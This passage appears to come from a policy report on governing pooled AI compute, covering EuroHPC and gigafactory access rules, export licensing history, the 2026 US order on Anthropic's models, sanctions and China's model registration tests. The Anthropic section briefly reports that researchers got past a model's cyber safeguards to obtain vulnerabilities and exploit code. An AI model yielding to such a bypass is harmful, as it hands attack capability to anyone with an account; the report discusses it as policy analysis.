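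| Extreme Scale | 75 | 63 million | 70% |
| Regular | 189 | 26 million | 29% |
| AI and data-intensive | 25 | 1 million | 1% |

AI projects received very little through their own route, although some projects on other routes may also have involved AI. The start-up routes opened only in 2025, so the AI share has probably grown since.

Neither set of totals counts the applicants EuroHPC refused or shows which countries the successful ones came from, so the totals can't show whether, say, Portuguese applicants do worse than French ones with similar proposals. The Governing Board should be able to find out, because the regulation requires it to monitor how much of the EU's machine time goes to each country and type of user. If it sees a problem, it can change the shares or pay for training. Operators also have to report each January on how the machines were used in the previous year. EuroHPC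 JU's *Publications* includes an annual activity report and a list of contracts and grants, but the list covers money, not machine time.

Evaluators working for the European Commission judged EuroHPC "particularly effective" at building shared infrastructure and giving European researchers and companies access to it. This is good evidence that many countries can run computing facilities together, but much weaker evidence that they share computing time fairly, since a programme can serve thousands of users well and still neglect particular groups.

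### Rules for the gigafactories

The gigafactories would be much larger and much more commercial. Each would have over four times as many advanced chips as the biggest supercomputer in the current AI programme and would cost perhaps €3–5 billion, according to the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025). The call for up to seven sites opened on July 30, 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports that the EU hopes to raise over €10 billion of public money and €20 billion from private investors. Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026) notes that only about €1 billion was committed when the call opened, and that the chips would still be American.

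The EU will pay up to 17% of the cost of an AI gigafactory's computing equipment, or promise to buy computing time worth that much. Participating countries must at least match the EU's contribution, and a private consortium pays for everything else, including the running costs. Computing time is divided in proportion to funding. If the EU contributes the full 17% and the countries match it but pay no more, public bodies will control 34% of the time, and the consortium can sell the other 66% to its own customers.

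The EU's share of computing time is free for public bodies, for companies doing certain EU-backed research, and for small and fast-growing firms working on their own innovations. The Governing Board must reserve some of this time for EU-funded research. It must also act if some types of user get far less time than they ask for, and it can make special rules for strategic or security projects. Developers of open frontier models can also get free time if they win an EU-wide competition.

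Foreign control matters more here than on the supercomputers. The company that represents a consortium must have its headquarters in the EU and be under European control. The call must restrict or exclude other consortium members from outside the participating countries if their involvement would harm the EU's "strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security". In principle, this restriction doesn't apply to companies from countries that have signed a cooperation agreement with the EU. Companies from other countries may qualify if they satisfy the security requirements.

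It is less clear which rule applies to foreign-owned users. A European subsidiary of an American company, such as a laboratory in Dublin, is "established" in the EU, which is the main test for the EU's share of the time. But the regulation also describes cooperation agreements as settling whether foreign-controlled companies may use a gigafactory at all.

Each gigafactory will also have a public governance body made up of the Commission and the countries that funded the site. The consortium needs this body's approval before it sells time to any customer from outside the EU and its partner countries whose access might raise concerns about those same strategic interests. This is probably the closest existing rule to the approval powers in the draft treaties, and it is very broad. The body could cite European "autonomy" to keep a hostile government away from sensitive data, or just to protect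 a European company from an American competitor. The regulation doesn't set a deadline for these decisions or list what counts as a concern.

The regulation's criteria for operators and users do not cover whether a model trained at a gigafactory might be dangerous. Separate EU law on AI covers some of that. So the gigafactories will provide evidence about how officials decide who may be a customer and who gets scarce computing time, but very little about how they would judge safety.

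### The United States, Britain, India and China

The American government's National AI Research Resource has been running as a pilot since January 2024. The National Science Foundation leads it but relies heavily on other federal agencies, which provide time on their supercomputers, and on companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, which donate cloud credits and other services. By summer 2025 the pilot had supported more than 400 research teams. To qualify, researchers and teachers must be based in the United States, and start-ups generally must already hold a federal grant.

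The early calls gave priority to safe and trustworthy AI, in line with a 2023 order by President Biden. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but his AI plan that July kept the programme. An election could therefore change an AI safety applicant's chances even if its proposal stayed the same. Donors also have some influence because they choose what to donate and can stop donating.

Britain's AI Research Resource uses publicly funded supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge. The Bristol machine, Isambard-AI, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and opened fully in July 2025. The government's science department sets the priorities, and the public research funder UKRI runs many of the competitions. The government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangers, was promised priority access in 2023. In January 2025 the government accepted a proposal to appoint programme directors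 who could quickly give promising projects large amounts of computing time, with considerable independence. A good director might back an unusual idea that a committee would reject. But a single director is easier to lobby than a committee, and outsiders can't assess the director's judgement unless the director publishes refusals as well as awards.

India rents most of its capacity. Under the IndiaAI Mission, private cloud companies offer chips at agreed prices and the government pays up to 40% of the bill for approved users. By late 2025 the scheme had about 38,000 chips, at an average price of around ₹65 (less than a dollar) an hour. Start-ups, universities and public bodies can apply.

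The mission also invited proposals for Indian foundation models, the large general models on which developers build other products. It received 506 and had chosen 12, about 2%, by September 2025. The IT ministry wanted models that worked well in Indian languages. One of the first winners, the start-up Sarvam AI, got 4,096 H100s for six months. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, those chips could perform about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in that time, more than 60 times the level at which their draft would ban training.

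The largest award went to BharatGen, a consortium led by the university IIT Bombay. It was to receive ₹988.6 crore (over $110 million), nearly a tenth of the mission's five-year budget. This may have been sensible, because splitting the chips equally among 506 applicants would have left nobody with enough to train a large model. But it also means that one ministry's decision had a big effect on who could build advanced AI in India with public support.

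Several Chinese cities use vouchers. Shenzhen offers up to 500 million yuan a year towards the cost of renting chips to train models. A company, university or research institute can reclaim up to half of its bill, to a maximum of 10 million yuan, and a start-up can reclaim up to 60%. Applicants find their own chips first, so officials have less say over the details of the work. But vouchers help only those who can pay the rest of the bill, and in a full pool the applicant would still need permission to run the job.

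### Repeat winners and reserved time

Acceptance rates are hard to compare across programmes because applicants ask for different things. INCITE, the American supercomputing programme, accepted about half its applicants for 2026, who wanted computing time for research projects. India's 506 applicants wanted the government to help them build entire foundation models, so many may have had little chance of acceptance.

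Some programmes favour or require companies that have already won public funding. European start-ups that have won innovation funding can skip EuroHPC's evaluation, and American start-ups need a federal grant before they can apply. These rules save reviewers from checking the same company twice. But panels often disagree about proposals of middling quality, so the first award may have been partly luck, and the rules turn that luck into a lasting advantage. An approval body could accept another agency's checks on whether a company is genuine and solvent, but decide for itself who gets computing time.

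Europe, Britain and India have all given officials ways to favour projects they consider nationally important. The danger in a shared pool is that each member would have its own idea of which projects qualify. Capping the time reserved for such projects and publishing a list of who used it would let smaller members see whether larger ones were taking most of it.

### When a refused applicant can still rent chips

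Applicants refused by these programmes can usually pay a cloud company instead. At an illustrative price of $3 an hour, the largest Fast Lane allocation would cost $150,000, which a start-up with investors could probably afford. The university's bacterial genome model would cost about $1.1 million, which is beyond most research groups, so a refusal may already end such a project. Sarvam's allocation would cost about $54 million. With full pooling, none of these applicants could rent chips elsewhere.

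The option to rent also affects who applies. OpenAI and Google don't need to ask EuroHPC for a few thousand chips, so its reviewers have never had to decide whether one of them may train its next model while a competitor waits. Most applicants have been researchers and small firms, whose projects matter far less to rivals and foreign governments. A body that controlled all the chips would face much heavier lobbying than these programmes have faced.

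The number of complaints is a poor measure of fairness. EuroHPC's applicants can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies, but a start-up that can rent the same chips next week has little reason to spend months on a complaint, even if it was refused unfairly.

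## Case histories: political use of dual-use export licensing

Dual-use export licensing covers technology with both civil and military uses. It gives officials far more power over applicants than a public computing programme does, because exporting without a required licence is illegal. Western governments have coordinated these controls since 1949, so they provide the longest record of officials deciding who may use such technology.

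### How officials decide on a licence

An American company that wants to sell advanced AI chips to a group of hospitals in Saudi Arabia first checks the control list, which describes items by their technical performance and shows which destinations require a licence. It then applies to the Commerce Department, stating who will use the chips (the end user) and for what purpose.

A 1995 executive order governs the review. Commerce sends the application to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which have 30 days to object, and treats silence as consent. If the departments disagree, a Commerce official decides. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a committee of senior officials, then to the cabinet, then to the president, so no single department has a veto. The process should take at most 90 days, not counting the time officials spend negotiating with the applicant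 or checking on the buyer.

Officials can approve the sale, refuse it, or attach conditions such as a ban on resale. Before refusing, they must give their reasons, as far as secrecy allows, and let the applicant reply. The US Commerce Department handled about 38,000 applications in the 2023 fiscal year, took 38 days on average, and refused 2% of them. Licensing deters more sales than the refusal rate shows, because companies seldom apply for sales they expect officials to block.

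Commerce can also bypass the control list by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a particular export now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often sent chip exporters such letters about particular Chinese customers and doesn't publish them.

### CoCom, 1949 to 1994

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) tried to keep military and dual-use technology from communist countries. Its members were the United States and its allies, eventually 17 countries. They met in Paris, had no treaty, and relied on each government to enforce the lists they agreed on. A member that wanted to sell a sensitive item on those lists had to ask the others for an exception, and any one of them could block it.

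CoCom approved most requests for exceptions, even though each needed the consent of all 17 members. If each member had independently refused a fifth of requests, only about 2% would have passed. But many members had no reason to object, and governments had a reason to approve others' requests if they expected to make their own soon.

The United States objected most often, and its allies suspected it of protecting American companies. In the late 1960s the British company ICL wanted to sell two large computers to a Soviet physics institute at Serpukhov. American officials feared that weapons designers would use them. They relented in 1971, after pressure from the British government and an agreement that ICL's staff would monitor the machines' use. This monitoring was an early form of workload verification. The allies' suspicion grew during the 1970s, when the United States requested more exceptions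 than any other member.

Governments also used licences to reward and punish. In July 1978 President Carter blocked the sale of an American computer to the Soviet news agency TASS after Soviet courts convicted two dissidents. The trials had not changed the security risk of the sale, and a French company later won the order. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States refused to support CoCom exceptions for the Soviet Union from 1980 to 1989. CoCom relaxed its rules for China in 1985, when Western governments saw China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, and shelved plans to relax them further after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

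Some of these decisions also had a security rationale, since selling to a country that has just invaded its neighbour is riskier. The technology could be dangerous too. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine secretly sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, and a Norwegian company supplied the controllers.

Scholars disagree about how much CoCom achieved. Gunnar Adler-Karlsson concluded in *Western Economic Warfare, 1947–1967* (1968) that the early embargo did little to slow Soviet military growth. Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992) is more favourable, and found that CoCom worked best when it kept to a short list of items with clear military value and the United States followed the rules it wanted others to follow. Cooperation suffered when American officials tried to damage the Soviet economy more broadly, or sought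 exceptions for American companies while blocking them for allied ones.

CoCom's members could tolerate vetoes partly because they kept control of their own goods. A government whose sale was vetoed could still allow it, though this would strain relations with other members. A member of a compute pool couldn't do the same if its chips were in a monitored site that the approval body could switch off. When governments replaced CoCom with the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996, they dropped the veto and let each member make its own licensing decisions.

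### American licences for AI chips, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that divided the world into three tiers.

| Tier | Members | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies | Few limits |
| 2 | About 120 countries | A national cap of about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027, with separate allowances for small orders and approved companies |
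| 3 | China, Russia and about 20 others | Almost none |

A country with 50,000 H100s could train a model like GPT-6 Astra in about eight months at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. The cap was the same for India as for Iceland. Ten European Union members were in the top tier, and the other 17, including Poland and Portugal, were in the middle tier. But governments could at least look up which tier they were in. The provision most clearly open to bargaining let a country double its cap by signing a technology security agreement with the United States.

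The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department argued that the rule would have held back American innovation and burdened companies with new requirements. No general rule replaced it, and the administration began making separate deals with countries and companies.

Nvidia's sales to China are the clearest example. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip there, which it had designed to comply with earlier limits. Officials relented in July. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from such chips in China, and President Trump said he had first asked for 20%. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%.

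*Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) explains that the administration expected tighter controls to hand the Chinese market to Huawei, Nvidia's local competitor. That is a reasonable argument for allowing these sales, but it doesn't explain the payments. If an H200 would help the Chinese military, it would help just as much after the US Treasury had taken a quarter of the price.

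It is harder to judge whether the Gulf deals were a political use of licensing. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates reached a preliminary agreement that could let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Its basic national cap would have allowed about 50,000 over three years. In return, the UAE promised to finance American data centres at least as large as those it built at home. In October, the Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was holding back chip approvals until the Emirati investments were settled. In November, the Commerce Department allowed the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

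The investment condition brought money into the United States, but it also had some security value because it kept Gulf computing from growing faster than American computing. An official could sincerely have wanted both. However, applicants from poorer countries could not have made a similar offer, even if their planned use was safer.

Delay can put pressure on applicants too. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of export license applications had stalled at the US Commerce Department, and one official called it the longest backlog in more than 30 years. Reuters attributed the backlog to turmoil at the agency, so most of the delay was probably not deliberate. But exporters can't easily tell whether a delay is a negotiating tactic.

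The newest rule, which covers remote use, has since November 19, 2026 required US licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips abroad without importing them. One of them, Moonshot, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, the Business Times reports in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

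Most members of a shared pool would use its chips remotely. If those chips were American, a foreign applicant might need a US licence even after the approval body had accepted its job. Unless the founding treaty exempted approved jobs from national export controls, the US government would have a veto not included in the voting rules.

### China's draft list

China's commerce ministry proposed its own controls on October 16, 2026, covering 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would control overseas deployment of restricted models but let foreigners use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would exempt technology already made public through papers or open-source releases. The ministry expects most AI technology to stay freely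 exportable and says one of its aims is to prevent misuse.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. A published list is easier to plan around than a private letter, but it is too early to know how officials would use their discretion over individual licences. The draft could also give China a hidden veto over a pool, because a Chinese developer might need its government's permission to run a restricted model on the pool's machines abroad.

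### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

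Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the warning to the government. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

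On June 12 Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

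Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Dawn. News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report on the letter, states that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts can be true if Lutnick named a risk that the law recognises but gave no evidence that these two models created it.

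The legal basis was weak in places. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two sources of authority: a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies and a regulation on diversion to foreign military intelligence. The law firm notes that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department had also advised, in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to cloud software isn't an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. The military intelligence regulation also concerns particular countries, but the letter covered all countries. A customer with employees in Canada sued within weeks.

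### What allies lost, and how access returned

British hospitals, companies and researchers suddenly lost access to Fable 5, according to Al Carns, a member of parliament (quoted in Nolan 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The British government asked the White House for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one (The Next Web, *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*).

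The European Union had just spent weeks negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos. The company offered it in early June, and the EU lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The EU then had to negotiate with the White House. The Jerusalem Post reports that organisations in more than 15 countries had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in systems including healthcare, power and water. The order therefore also took a defensive tool away from American allies. At that month's G7 summit, leaders discussed a scheme to give access to "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies.

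On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence he had relied on, whether other models had the same abilities, what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted, and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). An applicant to an approval body would want to know the same things before applying.

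Access returned in stages, and on June 26 Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees use Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that foreign governments and companies still didn't know when they would get access. American officials had worried that one of Anthropic's earlier partners, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too close to China.

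Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations while the company and the government discussed adding foreign ones.

In exchange, Anthropic agreed to find and fix security problems itself, tell the government about malicious use and work on standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). It also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts harmless coding work more often. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its most advanced models and significant compute for testing and research.

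This came close to licensing without a licensing law. Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order that made testing before release voluntary and expressly avoided a licensing system. But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the controls ended, Lutnick announced that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

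### Security or politics?

The security concern was reasonable on its face. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Since Fable 5 uses the same underlying model, a broad failure of its safeguards could have given those abilities to anyone with an account. Officials had little time to assess how serious the problem was. Reiners calls the order a kneejerk response made with the only tool available, and argues that a government wanting to coerce its allies would have chosen a less self-destructive method. Later that month, the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

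People who suspected political motives pointed to an earlier dispute, in which Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Anthropic tested eight other models and found that all of them, including the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7, could produce the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity leaders also asked the government to lift the controls. OpenAI received a request, whereas Anthropic had received an order backed by criminal penalties.

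The security explanation accounts for the order's timing better than its scope. The order closely followed Amazon's warning and ended after Anthropic had built a new filter. But fear of Chinese and Russian intelligence services doesn't obviously justify cutting off British hospitals, though a rushed official might have chosen a worldwide ban because it was simple. Outsiders can't tell whether the quarrel made officials harsher, because Commerce hasn't published its evidence or shown that it applied the same test to other models.

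Allies may care less about the motive than about the fact that one official could impose the embargo overnight. Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary in 2013, compares the damage to trust with that caused by Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026). When the EU later joined an American alliance on AI supply chains, its chief request was a guarantee of access to American chips and models, which, according to Reiners, it didn't get.

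### What made the decisions open to bargaining

| Decision | Who decided | Published test for approval | What the deciding government wanted or received |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom exceptions | Every member, each with a veto | None for the hardest cases | Support for its own requests; pressure on communist states |
| January 2025 chip rule | US government, by general rule | Tiers and caps | Security agreements, in return for higher caps |
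| Nvidia's sales to China | President and Commerce | Changed several times | 15%, later 25%, of revenue |
| Gulf chip licences | President and Commerce | None for the size of the allocation | Investment in the United States |
| Anthropic's models | Commerce Secretary | None | Security commitments, early access and compute |

Deals are easy to close when one person decides, because that person can deliver what the applicant wants. But replacing that person with a committee wouldn't end the bargaining. In CoCom, up to 17 governments held vetoes, and each could ask for something in return for its consent.

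Secret or missing criteria probably do more harm. An applicant that can't show it meets a published test has to find out what the official wants and offer that. Case-by-case decisions make this worse because nobody can check whether similar applicants got similar terms, especially when the files are confidential. The January 2025 rule came from a single government but left much less to negotiate. Where it let officials make agreements, they could offer doubled caps. Its weakness was that the next administration could drop it within four months, and a treaty would be harder to drop.

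An approval body will still need some discretion, because nobody can write a rule for every dangerous job in advance. It could limit the bargaining by imposing only conditions that reduce the danger its reviewers have identified. Under that test, officials could have required Anthropic's new filter but not Nvidia's payments. The Gulf investments would be harder to judge, since they changed where the world's compute was as well as who paid for it.

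## Case histories: denial of access as a sanction, and safety review that turned political

Officials who control a licence can bargain over it before a sale. They can also cut off someone who already depends on the technology, which is harsher. This threat would be much more serious if a compute pool held most of the world's chips, and the pool's members might use it in disputes unrelated to AI. The pool's reviewers might also start refusing jobs for political reasons while still calling their decisions safety reviews.

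### How a shared network becomes a weapon

In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how shared networks give some governments power over others. New users tend to join where most other users already are, so a few points in a network grow into hubs that handle most of the traffic. Companies usually build hubs to save money, but a government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

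SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between more than 11,000 banks and other institutions. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, the United States used SWIFT's data to find people funding terrorists. In 2012 the United States and Europe used SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks, as a Lawfare book review recounts.

Governments also need domestic institutions that can give the necessary orders. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States can watch much of the world's internet traffic but has no institutions for cutting other countries off the internet. It can both monitor payments and cut countries off from payment systems, provided its allies agree.

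A compute pool would be a hub that governments built deliberately. Its approval body would see every applicant's plans and could refuse any of them. The pool would be harder to work around than SWIFT, because banks can send payment instructions in other ways, but a laboratory can't train a model without chips.

### Iranian and Russian banks

In March 2012 SWIFT disconnected about 30 Iranian banks to comply with a new EU law, the first time it had cut off a country's banks this way. Iran's oil exports fell by more than half within two years, although a European oil embargo and American pressure on other buyers explain much of the fall. Iran also found ways around SWIFT, including barter agreements with oil buyers such as India, according to VOA (2012), the American state broadcaster. *The Impact of Sanctions Imposed by the European Union against Iran* estimates that the EU's general sanctions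 reduced the euro area's imports from Iran over four times as much as its exports there. That estimate covers more than the banking measures, so it doesn't isolate SWIFT's effect.

Iran expanded its nuclear programme, roughly doubling its installed centrifuges between early 2012 and late 2013. It then negotiated, accepted limits in 2015 and got most of its banks reconnected to SWIFT in early 2016. This case is the best evidence that denying access can work, and it involved a specific demand, a united coalition and a credible promise to restore access. The United States broke that promise when it left the deal in 2018. SWIFT suspended Iranian banks again that November, although the EU still supported the deal, and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019.

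The sanctions also hurt ordinary Iranians. Medicine was exempt, but many banks refused to handle payments for it because they feared American penalties. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that patients with cancer and rare diseases were struggling to get drugs.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU had seven Russian banks disconnected from the SWIFT payment messaging network in March and three more, including the largest, Sberbank, in June. It left Gazprombank connected so that European countries could keep paying for gas. By one estimate, the first round cut EU exports to Russia by 24%, on top of the effect of export controls. Russia's trade with non-Western countries suffered less, and the war continued.

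Rival systems have grown, but slowly. Russia started building its own messaging system in 2014, after foreign politicians first suggested disconnecting the country, and the system had about 550 users ten years later. China's cross-border payment system handled about 175 trillion yuan in 2024, more than twice as much as in 2021, though China was promoting its currency anyway. A European channel for trade with Iran completed only one transaction before it closed in 2023. Countries excluded from a compute pool would find it even harder to build a rival, because they would need chip factories.

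### Physicists and cloud customers

Russia was never a member of CERN, but it contributed about 4.5% of the budget for experiments at CERN's largest accelerator. After Russia invaded Ukraine, CERN's council decided not to renew its cooperation agreement with Russia, which expired on November 30, 2024. Nearly 500 specialists lost access. Whether scientists lost access depended on their employer, so Russians who worked for institutes elsewhere could stay. CERN also kept its agreement with an international research institute near Moscow that Russia largely funds.

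When CERN excluded Russia over the invasion of Ukraine, it had to find about 40 million Swiss francs to replace equipment Russia had promised for an upgrade. An argument over whether to name Russian institutes as affiliations also delayed the journal publication of more than 200 papers. The exclusion had no visible effect on the war, and its supporters mainly wanted to condemn the invasion.

Cloud companies can cut off a single person. In February 2025, the US government imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider, and that some charities had stopped working with the court. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. In July, judges refused to withdraw the warrants,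 and the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

A company may also do more than the law requires. In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services within days. Nayara sued in Delhi, arguing that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after cutting them off. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* warns that a handful of companies can already withdraw access to AI at will, and that their home governments may force them to.

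### Exclusion as a reason to join

Proposals for pooled compute exclude some countries from the start, partly to persuade them to join. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt to dangerous development has to cover every country. They expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would catch up with today's frontier in a couple of years. They would offer access to AI infrastructure as one benefit of joining, and use economic sanctions if such benefits weren't enough.

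This is a better reason for exclusion than a trade dispute, because a hidden project in one country could endanger all the others. The excluded country also knows what it must do to get access, as Iran did before 2015. But exclusion can give countries more reason to steal models or race to build their own, so Forethought wants countries outside the project it proposes to benefit from it too.

The 2025 draft agreement might still let non-members rent monitored chips over the internet. If the coalition also forbade remote use, a hospital could lose its diagnostic model because its government hadn't signed the agreement. Keeping chips out of a country makes a secret training run harder, but stopping the hospital from running an approved model remotely does little for safety and mainly adds pressure on the government.

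### China's registration tests

China reviews generative AI for safety and political content in the same process. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering the Chinese public a service that could influence opinion. The rules require services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites subversion or damages the country's image.

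A technical document from February 2024 lists 31 risks to test. Eight are classed as violations of core socialist values, including terrorism and pornography as well as subversion. The others include discrimination, breaches of privacy and theft of trade secrets. Companies must draw samples from their own banks of test questions.

| Type of question | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Covering all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
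| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

A model is expected to answer some questions about China's political system, history and heroes, so a company can't pass by making its model avoid politics altogether. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were also questioning models directly, in a process that could take months.

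China's internet regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 611 by November 2025, so many developers can pass its review. It publishes the names of registered services but not its refusals, so outsiders cannot tell how many services failed on political grounds.

Political control was one of the system's purposes from the beginning, so this is not an example of a safety review that became political later. It does show how easily reviewers can add political tests, since they can use the same staff, samples and pass marks. The members of an international body would probably never agree on a list of forbidden opinions, but they might agree to forbid models that threaten "social stability" and then interpret the phrase differently.

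### Anti-terrorism rules and charities

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist finance. In October 2001 it told governments to review their laws on non-profit organisations, which it considered particularly vulnerable to abuse by terrorists. Governments had a strong reason to comply, because a country that FATF lists as having weak controls can find it harder to do business with foreign banks.

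Some governments then used terrorist financing as a reason to restrict their critics. In December 2020 Turkey passed a law, officially about the financing of weapons of mass destruction, that let its interior ministry suspend charity staff who were being prosecuted for terrorism offences. That same month Uganda accused two civil society groups of financing terrorism and froze their accounts. One was helping to organise observers for the January 2021 election, and the government did not unfreeze the accounts until February.

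Banks disrupted charities' work even without political motives. The Charity & Security Network found in 2017 that two thirds of American charities working abroad had problems such as delayed transfers and closed accounts. A bank loses very little by turning away a small charity but could face a huge fine for handling a payment to terrorists.

FATF did not intend these results. In 2016 it dropped its claim that non-profits were particularly vulnerable, and in 2023 it told governments to take only focused and proportionate measures. But that took 22 years, and changing an international standard doesn't repeal the national laws based on it.

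### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or invoke a law that could force it to provide services considered essential to national security.

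Anthropic refused, and on February 27 Hegseth ordered the designation. He also announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Emil Michael, an under secretary, gave the reasons for the designation in a memo dated March 2. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations, had insisted on restrictions that went beyond the law, and had questioned the use of its technology in an operation. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

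The Pentagon relied on two laws, and the courts have reached different conclusions about them. Congress passed the first after becoming concerned in 2010 about attacks on military computer systems. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation under this law was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's criticism (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She reasoned that Anthropic had shown it couldn't change or shut down a model once the military had installed it, and that the government no longer relied on its claim about secret access. She also noted that on March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic about a contract, "I think we are very close here."

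The second law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. The majority held that the law does not require a bad motive. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version and that the military can't use old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law is about deception and sabotage, and that Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly.

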